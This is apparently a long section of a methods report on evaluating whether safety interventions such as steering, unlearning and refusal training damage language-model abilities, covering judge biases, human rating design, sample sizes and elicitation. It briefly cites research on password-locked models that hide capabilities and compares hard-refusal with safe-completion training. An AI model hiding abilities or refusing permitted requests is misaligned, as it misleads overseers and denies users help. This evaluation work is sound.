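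After correction for the number of tests, 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours were coupled, depending on the model. Steering a behaviour had about 22 to 33 side effects. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at several times the usual strength. Text can therefore pass a check for perplexity and repetition even when steering has changed dozens of its other properties.

Most of the changes are small. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points between the most negative and most positive steering strengths, so the change from the unsteered model is only about half as large. The largest side effects in Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point over the full range.

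These are changes in behaviour and may not reflect a loss of ability. About 64% of the variation lay along a single axis, from elaborate answers with explanations and examples to terse ones. A model that has become terse may still be able to explain a proof when asked.

The cosine between two steering vectors explains little of the coupling because it is the same in both directions, while side effects often differ by direction. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A steering vector's similarity to the refusal vector also didn't predict its effect on refusals.

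### Searching for differences that nobody expected

A rubric limits the judge to properties that someone thought to ask about. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use language models both to propose how an intervention changed a model and to test those proposals.

One method groups prompts by topic and runs the original and modified models on the same prompts. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ, for instance that the modified model gives vaguer answers. A cheaper judge model then reads the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model. If the hypothesis is useful, the original model's answers should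 get higher ratings. The test excludes the answers GPT-5 used to write the hypothesis.

Pope and colleagues measure the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the modified one, counting ties as half. If three original answers have ratings of 80, 60 and 55, and three modified answers have 70, 50 and 40, the original answer has the higher rating in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings don't separate the models, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Somers' D, which ROSCOE used for damaged solutions, is 2 × AUC − 1.

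With N answers, half from each model, and no real difference between the models, the AUC has a standard error of about 1/√(3N). The researchers test each hypothesis for significance and use a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. To check the whole method, they used the prompt to give one copy of a model a hidden persona, such as an interest in music. In every run, across 36 personas, at least one hypothesis from a group of prompts about some other trait identified the persona.

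The method was then applied to three real interventions. The persona prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement, the factual completions were openings of sentences from Wikipedia, and the third set of prompts came from TruthfulQA. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona prompts (135 hypotheses) | Factual completions (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
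|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits with ROME | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

A fixed test can miss damage that appears in free-form answers. After the factual edits, results on a benchmark that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the persona statements changed by only 0.015 on average. But in free-form answers, the edited model often turned the prompt into a psychological questionnaire or drifted into the politics of Belarus and Albania. One of the ten edits had taught it that somebody died in Tirana, Albania's capital.

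The unlearned model, a version of Llama 2 7B, more often left completions blank, asked the user to supply the missing words, or gave generic and incorrect facts. None of the hypotheses about these completions mentioned Harry Potter, so they describe possible damage outside the forget set. But the separation was weak, with an average AUC of about 0.59 and a maximum of 0.644. The average is probably a little too high because it includes only hypotheses that passed the test.

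The weak separation doesn't establish that the damage is mild, as Pope and colleagues conclude it is. If 18% of the modified model's answers were useless and got lower ratings than every original answer, while the rest were indistinguishable from the original's, the AUC would be 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. Slightly vaguer wording in every answer could produce the same value. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to look at the distribution of ratings or read the lowest-rated answers.

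No hypothesis passed the test on persona prompts, but the test could have missed a difference as weak as those in the completions. With 400 answers per hypothesis, a lone difference among the 135 hypotheses would need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass. Widespread differences are unlikely, however, because the average AUC across the persona hypotheses was 0.50.

A bigger concern is that the unlearning result depends on the judge. The main experiments used a Qwen model to rate the answers. When the researchers repeated the tests with other judges, the average number of validated differences per set of prompts fell from 3.33 to 0.33 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and to 0.67 with GPT-5-nano. Qwen may be more sensitive, since it also found more differences than the others after the factual edits. But the evidence for damage from this unlearning is much weaker than ten validated differences would suggest.

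The method still generates leads cheaply, at about nine cents per hypothesis. A developer who applies it should compare the original model with itself as a baseline and follow up on any leads with ordinary tests. In the Harry Potter case, that would mean asking both models for facts with known answers. The search can also miss damage that appears only in long solutions, because Pope and colleagues limited answers to 112 tokens.

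### Where judges go wrong

Some judges prefer an answer because of its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs of answers and swapped the order. The weak judge Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax models changed 11.7 to 14.7%. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that were highly consistent across repeats but had a severe position bias.

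Randomising the order of the two answers stops position bias from favouring one model, but the bias still makes real differences look smaller. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 15% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 50% = 58.5%. Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts change with the order, and the evaluator can count those as ties.

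Evidence is mixed on how much answer length biases language-model judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity*, which included leading models released up to April 2026, found a length bias below 0.011 and recommends that evaluators stop treating it as a main concern in standard pairwise tests. The first paper's padding test is probably harsher than the second's comparison of ordinary answers.

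Evaluators should still check response length after a safety intervention, because the modified model may add long warnings or stop explaining its answers. *Metric Match* (2026) describes the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses regression to remove the effect of length from the judge's preferences. However, if the modified model's solutions are shorter because they omit necessary steps, this correction may hide part of the damage. Evaluators should therefore report the win rate with and without the correction.

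Judges also respond to style and tend to favour models similar to themselves, according to evidence reviewed in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026). This matters when a language model wrote the safety fine-tuning examples. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training data for RealSafe-R1, so as a judge it might prefer RealSafe-R1's answers for their familiar style. A judge from another model family is safer.

When measuring capability damage, the errors a judge misses may matter most. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites FBI, a 2024 benchmark of answers deliberately made worse in their facts, reasoning, coherence or instruction following. Judges often missed these flaws. Today's judges are stronger, but so are the models they check, and a judge can't reliably find a mistake in a calculation that it would get wrong itself. Giving the judge the correct solution helps, because it then only has to compare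 the two. If a program can check the final answer, that check doesn't need a judge.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Under the model of dependent errors in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a correlation of 0.5 between the three judges' errors reduces this to 81.6%, hardly better than one judge. Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. In the study of 67 behaviours, a second judge from another model family ranked answers almost as the main judge did, with a correlation of 0.93, but the two could still make the same mistakes.

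It is better to measure the judge's errors on the task at hand, since a judge that does well on one test may do poorly on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to the next. An evaluator can take correct answers from both models, plant an error in half of them, and count how often the judge notices. If the judge flags a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the correct ones, then

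apparent rise in errors = (s − f) · true rise in errors

If the judge flags 60% of wrong answers (s = 0.6) and 10% of correct ones (f = 0.1), a true rise of 10 points in the error rate appears as 5. Dividing the apparent rise by s − f corrects for this, but only if s and f are the same for both models. Suppose both models get 20% of answers wrong and s is the same for both, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the original model's correct answers and 15% of the modified model's because the modified model's are shorter. The modified model then appears to make 4 points more errors, although its accuracy hasn't changed. The test therefore needs answers from both models, and the evaluator should compare s and f between them before applying any correction.

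## Comparing automatic metrics with human judgments

Researchers check an automatic metric by asking people to rate a set of texts and calculating how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The result depends heavily on whether they correlate scores for single texts or average scores for whole systems.

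### Why averages agree better than single scores

Suppose a person's rating of a text is the general quality of the system that wrote it plus a deviation particular to that text. The metric's score is the same general quality plus an unrelated deviation. If quality varies between systems with variance V, and both deviations have variance W, then

correlation over single texts = V / (V + W)

correlation over averages of n texts = V / (V + W/n)

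When the variance within systems is four times the variance between them (W = 4V), the correlation is 0.20 over single texts and 0.91 over averages of 40 texts. The metric still gives no information about which of two texts from the same system is better. Averaging raises the correlation only by removing the variation in ratings that the metric fails to predict.

Someone testing a safety intervention has two systems, the original and the modified model, which are usually close in quality. With only two systems, the correlation between average metric scores and average human ratings is always 1 or −1, so it can't show how well the metric tracks human judgment. The evaluator has to rely on correlations from other research, in which the systems often differed far more in quality.

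*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022), an older study, shows how large the gap can be. The researchers collected eight systems' rewrites of 80 sentences, from informal to formal English or the reverse. Two people rated the fluency of each of the 640 rewrites from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with perplexity under a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on text in the target style. For individual texts, they used a form of Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs on which the perplexity and human rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

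| Direction | Over eight systems (Pearson) | Over single texts (tau) | Within one system (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.62 |
| Formal to informal | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.42 |

The columns use different statistics, so their values aren't directly comparable. A tau of 0.52 means that the perplexity ranking matched human judgments on 76% of pairs, and a tau of 0.35 means that it matched on 67.5%.

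The correlation of 0.96 on formal text is less impressive than it looks, because perplexity mainly had to separate two groups of systems. Five had average perplexities between 26 and 57, and the other three were between 152 and 218. On informal text, one system had a perplexity of 6,962, while the others were between 24 and 205. If the researchers correlated these averages, the correlation of 0.65 mostly reflects how people rated that one system. Informal sentences written by people had a perplexity of 115, worse than six of the eight systems.

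Disagreement between raters also limits how high the correlation can be, but it doesn't explain values this low. The two raters' fluency scores correlated at 0.66. By a standard formula, the average of two such raters has a reliability of 2 × 0.66/1.66 = 0.80. A metric that perfectly captured what the two sets of scores had in common would correlate with that average at √0.80, or about 0.89.

Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found even weaker results for perplexity on output from newer systems, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The systems either reversed the sentiment of a sentence or rewrote a toxic sentence politely. The table gives Pearson correlations with human fluency ratings for English, apparently calculated over individual texts.

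| Metric | Reversing sentiment | Removing toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 perplexity | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.43 | 0.16 |

GPT-4 was clearly better on sentiment but hardly better than fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxicity. Its advantage was larger for overall quality, where its scores had correlations of 0.62 to 0.78 with human judgments across the two tasks and three languages, compared with −0.04 to 0.32 for a combination of older metrics. Perplexity may have done worse than in the earlier study partly because recent systems rarely write badly, so their fluency varies little.

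Which automatic metric agrees best with human judgments can depend on the correlation coefficient used. As a measure of how well a sentence kept its meaning after sentiment reversal, the cosine similarity of embeddings had a higher Pearson correlation with human judgments than GPT-4 did (0.54 against 0.42), but GPT-4 had a higher rank correlation (0.36 against 0.27).

All these texts came from style transfer, not from models changed by a safety intervention. Even in the detoxification task, the systems were rewriting text. The coefficients are a reason to distrust small differences in perplexity, but they don't measure how well perplexity tracks quality after unlearning or steering.

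### Human ratings of unlearned and steered models

Few studies have people compare the original and modified models on abilities the intervention should have preserved. Most human ratings in this field compare one method with another or check whether the intervention had its intended effect.

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to what is needed. The researchers made a small Llama 2 model unlearn facts about TOFU's invented authors. Three volunteers then rated answers from five methods on a scale from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 100 sampled questions, some about authors to forget and some about authors to retain. The table covers the retained authors. ReLearn trains the model on substitute answers, and D2F, the researchers' own method, tries to remove only the sensitive facts from an answer.

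| Method | Perplexity | Fluency by GPT-4o (1–5) | Fluency by people (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7.10 | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| NPO | over 100 million | 3.80 | 1.38 |
| DPO | 7.18 | 3.87 | 2.55 |
| ReLearn | 21.43 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| D2F | 6.96 | 4.76 | 2.73 |

People found the gradient ascent model's output nearly unreadable and the DPO model's fairly fluent, although the two models had almost the same perplexity. The NPO model's human rating was almost the same as the gradient ascent model's, but their perplexities differed by a factor of more than ten million. Gradient ascent also reduced perplexity far below the original model's 19.40, which counts as a large improvement by this metric.

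The cause is probably that Cong and colleagues calculated each modified model's perplexity on its own answers. This perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the text it generates, and repetition lowers it too. In one example, the gradient-ascent model repeated "the" and gave its top token a probability of 0.93.

Across the five methods, the rank correlation with the human volunteers' ratings is 0.7 for perplexity and 0.8 for GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o rated NPO nearly level with DPO, while the volunteers rated NPO last. GPT-4o rated a different sample of answers, which may explain part of the disagreement. The volunteers did not rate the original model, so their scores show which method did the least harm but not how much harm it did.

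*Learn while Unlearn* (2024) includes human ratings of the original models, which were small versions of GPT-Neo. People rated the smallest one 3.1 before unlearning and 5.7 after it. This improvement is weak evidence about capability, because raters gave a single score for both coherence and avoiding the deleted material. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.89 between human and GPT-4 ratings. This was calculated over 12 averages, for four models in three sizes, including one from a method that reduced the model to repeating "the". It doesn't show whether GPT-4 and people agreed about individual answers.

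Other studies of unlearning used human judgments to measure different things. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) had 20 people judge how models responded to questions about the deleted facts. *Quark* (2022) was an early method that used reinforcement learning to unlearn traits such as negative sentiment. Three raters compared each pair of texts on grammar and coherence, which cover only a small part of what a model can do.

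*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), from OpenAI, contains the largest human comparison for safety fine-tuning. It compares two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to help as far as it safely could. For 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, three to five reviewers saw both answers in random order, without model names, and could declare a tie. They found the model trained to help more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. The design is good, but both models had been through safety training, and every prompt came from a pool related to illicit behaviour. The comparison therefore measures which training is better on sensitive requests, and cannot detect damage to other abilities such as programming.

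In steering research, people mostly check the automatic judge. *Through the LENS* (2026) collected ten ratings for each of 80 texts from steered or prompted vision-language models, to see whether a judge agreed about fluency and the target concept. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) did something similar for 100 texts from steered diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Two of the paper's authors scored fluency from 1 to 5 and agreed on 66% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.24. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

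κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the score that human annotators agreed on after discussion for 73% of the texts. Agreement was at least 78% for the best and worst fluency scores, but only 55% for the middle score of 3. Mild damage is likely to produce texts in this middle range.

Izawa and colleagues tested their coherence judge on 60 pairs of answers, ten for each persona and half from each model. In every pair, the judge had given one answer more than 80 points and the other between 10 and 30. Three non-native English speakers chose the more coherent answer in each pair, and they agreed with the judge on 55, 56 and 54 pairs, or 91.7% on average. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the check included only pairs with large score gaps.

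The raters agreed with the judge on every pair for the sycophantic, humorous and passionate personas, and on an average of 83% of pairs for the other three. The judge's scores for the two answers in each pair were at least 50 points apart. Izawa and colleagues also noticed that incoherent answers often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially for the three personas with perfect agreement. The raters may have recognised some broken answers by their appearance, although with ten pairs per persona the overlap could be a coincidence.

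### What people miss

Human ratings can also be wrong. People readily notice gibberish, repetition and refusals, but they can miss a wrong answer that is fluently written. In the pencil problem, "17 × 6 = 112" looks as good as "17 × 6 = 102" to anyone who doesn't redo the multiplication, and a rater with 50 more answers to read may well skip that check.

Raters may be unable to find errors outside their own field. The online workers who checked RippleBench answered fewer than half of its biology questions correctly without the source facts. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), a study of steering, recruited online raters for their fluency in English. They scored the correctness of base and steered answers from 0 to 5, but their scores partly measure how correct an answer sounds.

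Length and confidence can affect that impression, because long answers look thorough and firm ones look knowledgeable. If steering makes a model terse, raters may mark it down even though it has lost no knowledge. If fine-tuning removes its expressions of doubt, they may prefer the new answers even when more of them are wrong. Length needs checking, as it does with a language-model judge. For human ratings, the check is whether the preference remains among pairs of answers of similar length.

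Programs should check any results they can, such as arithmetic or code that has tests, so that people can concentrate on the explanation. Raters should be specialists when a program can't check the result and spotting an error takes training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human preferences, required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for questions in other languages. A developer who has used unlearning to remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model needs someone with a biology background to judge whether its answers about vaccines have got worse.

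### A protocol for comparing two models

The evaluator selects prompts from ordinary use and from the abilities most at risk, and generates one answer from each model with the same settings. Each rater sees the two answers side by side, in random order and without model names. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), the raters also had a checklist of what each task required, and could not see automatic scores or one another's judgments. A test for capability damage can use the same methods.

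Raters can still identify a model with recognisable habits after its name is removed. *BLEUBERI* (2025), which compared two ways of training a model to follow instructions, deleted stock opening phrases before showing the answers to raters. After a safety intervention, new long warnings may be part of the damage, so the evaluator should leave them in and accept that some raters will guess which model is which.

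Raters should be able to declare a tie, and the report should give wins, losses and ties separately. *BLEUBERI* instead reports how often each of its two raters found the new model at least as good as the comparison model (67.5% and 52.5%). This counts every tie in the new model's favour. If two equally good models tied on 40% of prompts, each would be "at least as good" on 70%.

To plan the study, let p be the share of untied pairs in which raters prefer the original model. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the required number of untied pairs is

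n = [ (1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| Preference for the original | Untied pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 2,471 |
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 65% | 67 |

If a quarter of the comparisons end in ties, detecting a 55% preference takes about 820 pairs (617/0.75). Published comparisons are usually much smaller. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), one author rated 20 pairs of answers from models before and after post-training. A comparison that small can reliably detect only a preference of about three to one or stronger.

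A 55% preference for the original model can reflect substantial damage. Suppose the modified model's answer is clearly worse on 10% of prompts and equally good on the rest. Raters who must always choose will prefer the original on that 10% and on half of the remaining 90%, which gives 55%. If they notice only half of the bad answers, the preference shrinks to 52.5%, and the study needs four times as many pairs to detect the difference.

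Allowing ties helps because it removes some of the guesses. If the raters in this example notice every bad answer and call half of the equal pairs ties, they prefer the original on 32.5% of prompts and the modified model on 22.5%. The original then wins 59% of the untied pairs, and the evaluator needs about 340 pairs, including ties, instead of 617.

Several people should rate each pair, since one person's taste can decide the result. In *BLEUBERI*, both raters had a clear preference in only 63 of 120 pairs. Their kappa on those pairs was 0.34, which means they agreed on about 67% of them if each option was equally likely by chance. The evaluator should report how often raters agree, because low agreement may mean that the answers hardly differ or that the instructions were unclear.

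However, adding raters is not a substitute for adding prompts. Three people who each rate the same 200 pairs produce 600 verdicts, but if verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, they are only as informative as 600/(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 375 independent verdicts. The simplest solution is to count the majority verdict on each pair once. With three raters for each of 617 pairs and three minutes per rating, the work takes about 93 hours, not allowing for ties.

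In a test for damage, someone with the right expertise should re-examine pairs on which raters disagree strongly, because these may contain subtle errors that only one rater caught. Discarding such pairs, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* did to clean its data, could remove those errors from the test. Adding a few control pairs with a planted error will show how often raters notice one. *Quark* used a similar control when it mixed real Wikipedia passages with machine-written ones and confirmed that people rated the real ones highest.

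If the verdicts split evenly, the evaluator can report the largest preference consistent with the data. With 617 untied pairs, this upper 95% bound is about 53.3%. The evaluator can also use the verdicts to test a language-model judge or another metric, provided they count agreement on each pair and include pairs that the metric scored similarly.

### When users notice first

A company that changes a deployed model also gets evidence from its users, who try far more tasks than any test contains. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the other two disrupted the choice of tokens, occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English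 answers.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also affected only some requests. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, so many users saw nothing wrong while others had repeated trouble.

The case shows that a developer's tests can miss a real loss of quality that is obvious to some users. It doesn't show that safety training causes such losses, since none of the bugs was a safety intervention. Complaints are poor measurements because users rarely see both versions answer the same prompt, and they may blame the model when the task was harder. A developer can get better evidence by saving the prompts, with permission, and running both versions on them in a blinded comparison.

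## Eliciting abilities to tell lost from hidden

Benchmarks, judges, raters and users all assess how a model performs when simply asked to do a task. If it does worse after a safety intervention, these assessments can't show whether the ability is lost or only hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well under the prompt in use, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it answer well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't.

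To prove that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator would have to try every reasonable prompt. In practice, the evaluator tries harder and harder to elicit the ability, and each failure is further evidence that the ability is lost rather than hidden.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show that a low score can be misleading. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then trained the damaged model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it reached 96% when they repeated this at the end of the new training. The model could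 not have worked out one invented person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept the facts.

They call this spurious forgetting. In their safety experiment, later training had removed refusals, and ten examples were enough to restore them. The experiment doesn't test whether safety training hides useful skills.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear from a model's answers but remain stored in the model. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose home towns, employers and other attributes came from a separate list for each group. They then trained it on new people whose attributes came only from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined, though none of those facts reappeared in training.

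To find the cause, they split the change in the model's scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = shared change + change specific to the fact

The shared change is the average change across all old facts of the same kind. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Training on the new people had pushed every answer towards B's list, including answers about A. In a simplified version of the model, the right answer still ranked first among the answers on A's list for most facts about A, even at the worst point. The shared push hid these facts, while the changes specific to each fact caused a lasting loss, so a single drop in score can include both hidden and lost facts.

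They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model. Recall of old facts recovered with more training when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. Even in the product case, removing the largest component of each weight change restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size restored none. An ability that doesn't return with further training may therefore still be hidden rather than lost.

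None of these experiments involved a safety intervention. Fine-tuning on a thousand near-identical refusals also pushes a model towards a narrow set of answers, so a similar shift is plausible, but nobody has shown it here.

### When the ordinary score stays the same

A model can also lose abilities without its score changing. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems half the time, and the modified model always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem. With four attempts, the original model solves about 94 problems (100 × (1 − 0.5⁴)) and the modified model still solves 50.

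*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern in fine-tuned models. As a model's answers to each problem converge on a single answer, its chance of solving that problem moves towards 0 or 1. Its average success rate can stay the same or rise while the number of problems it can solve at all falls.

Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning improved the first attempt but lowered success over many attempts, and work in which base models overtook models trained by reinforcement learning when both had enough attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of this kind. With 5 or 10 attempts, the trained models mostly did better than their base models, and when they did worse, their first attempts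 had usually got worse too. The results may be compatible, because the base models in the cited work pulled ahead only after tens or hundreds of attempts. All this evidence comes from training meant to improve reasoning, so anyone evaluating a safety intervention has to run the test themselves.

### Elicitation methods in order of cost

Whatever the method, the evaluator has to put the same effort into the original model as into the modified one, with the same number of prompts tried, answers sampled and training steps. Better prompts usually help both models, so a modified model that reaches the score the original got without them hasn't necessarily recovered. If the evaluator searches for the best prompt, each model needs its own search with the same budget, using questions outside the final test.

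When testing a steered model, the evaluator has to keep the steering vector on, at the same strength and layer, throughout elicitation. Switching it off restores the original model, which shows only that steering never changed the weights. For any intervention, the evaluator also has to repeat the safety tests under the elicitation conditions. Elicitation can bring back hazardous knowledge that an intervention removed on purpose, so a test for damage should use only harmless tasks.

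**Clearer instructions** are easy to add. The evaluator can ask for a final line containing only the answer, or for the reasoning before the answer. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of prompt on six models and seven benchmarks. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompts, 61.4% with a more structured template and 66.2% when the template also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The template and the reasoning request together added only 164 tokens to each prompt.

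The gain from the best prompt ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini, a reasoning model, to 12.6 for the small model Qwen3 4B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 6.1 points behind o3 Mini with standard prompts and 3.4 points behind when each had its best prompt, so the prompts accounted for almost half of the gap. A format that looks clearer to a person can also lower scores. The structured template without the reasoning request reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GSM8K from 84.0% to 77.3%. Trying several formats is therefore better than relying on one.

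**Worked examples** in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. In tests by Aali and colleagues, automatically chosen examples added more than 1,700 tokens per question, but average accuracy was 66.3%, hardly better than with the reasoning request alone. Examples may help more when an intervention has disrupted the answer format.

An intervention can also change how well a model uses examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared ways of restoring safety to Llama 2 7B and measured how much five examples improved its scores. On the common-sense test PIQA, the examples added 1.3% after the paper's own method and little or nothing after the others. Differences this small may be noise, but the comparison is useful because a score without examples can't show whether the model has become worse at using them.

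Examples need particular care with steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled the log-odds that a model shows a behaviour as a sum:

log-odds = starting value + effect of steering + effect of examples

The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out steering strengths. Since the effects of prompt examples and steering add up, examples can offset a steering vector. If an ability returns because the examples have cancelled the intervention, the score describes something close to the original model. The evaluator should check that the intervention still has its intended effect with the same examples in the prompt.

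**Several samples with the best kept** can find abilities that a model uses only occasionally. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If the evaluator samples n answers to a question and c of them are right, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) counts combinations, as in McNemar's test. With 2 right answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. The evaluator averages this over all the questions.

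Pass@k needs a program that can check answers and questions whose answers are hard to guess. On a four-option test, a model guessing at random has a 90% chance of choosing correctly at least once in eight attempts. Pass@k also doesn't measure how varied the correct answers are. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions. Pass@32 on GSM8K was about 97% for both, but the correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording after reinforcement learning.

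Their test on harder mathematics shows why the comparison should include the original model. With one or two attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 3 to 3.5 points below the original, and the model trained by reinforcement learning showed no gain. Comparing only the two trained models would show a clear lead for the second, which could be mistaken for a gain in ability. Its estimated change from the original ran from −0.7 points with one attempt to −3.7 with 16. Neither change was statistically significant, but a real loss at 16 attempts remains possible.

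**Light fine-tuning** takes the most resources and is usually the strongest method. The evaluator briefly trains copies of both models on a harmless task, then tests them on different questions. For a steered model, the steering vector must be on during training as well as testing. The safety tests then matter even more after training, because training may adjust the weights to compensate for the vector.

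In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used brief training to test whether damage from unlearning was reversible. In Yi-6B, gradient ascent on paper abstracts and computer code lowered accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 49.5% at the highest learning rate. One pass of training on the forgotten material restored it to within 3 points of the original. This shows that the damage was reversible, but the training also undid the unlearning, so it doesn't show that the ability was available while the intervention was in force. Training on retained or unrelated text restored performance more slowly. After many rounds of aggressive unlearning, some models didn't recover at all.

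The choice of training data can matter more than the intervention. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Their proposed method needs only one question with a known answer. It first uses reinforcement learning on that question to teach the model the format, then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the initial question changed the result by less than 1%.

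### The hidden share

Let s₀ and s₁ be the ordinary scores of the original and modified models, and e₀ and e₁ their scores after equal elicitation. Then

apparent loss A = s₀ − s₁

remaining loss R = e₀ − e₁

hidden share = 1 − R/A

Suppose the original model scores 62 and the modified model scores 50. With better instructions and light fine-tuning, they score 66 and 63. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 3, so 75% of the apparent loss was hidden ability. Someone who elicited only the modified model would compare 63 with 62 and conclude that no ability was lost.

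The hidden share includes every loss that elicitation can reverse, including needless refusals and wrong formats. The remaining loss is what this amount of elicitation didn't recover, and more effort might reduce it.

The ratio can mislead, as the other cases in the table show.

| Case | s₀ | s₁ | e₀ | e₁ | A | R | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hidden | 62 | 50 | 66 | 63 | 12 | 3 | 75% |
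| Small apparent loss | 62 | 60 | 66 | 65 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Best performance fell | 62 | 62 | 74 | 68 | 0 | 6 | undefined |
| Test too easy | 80 | 60 | 98 | 97 | 20 | 1 | 95% |

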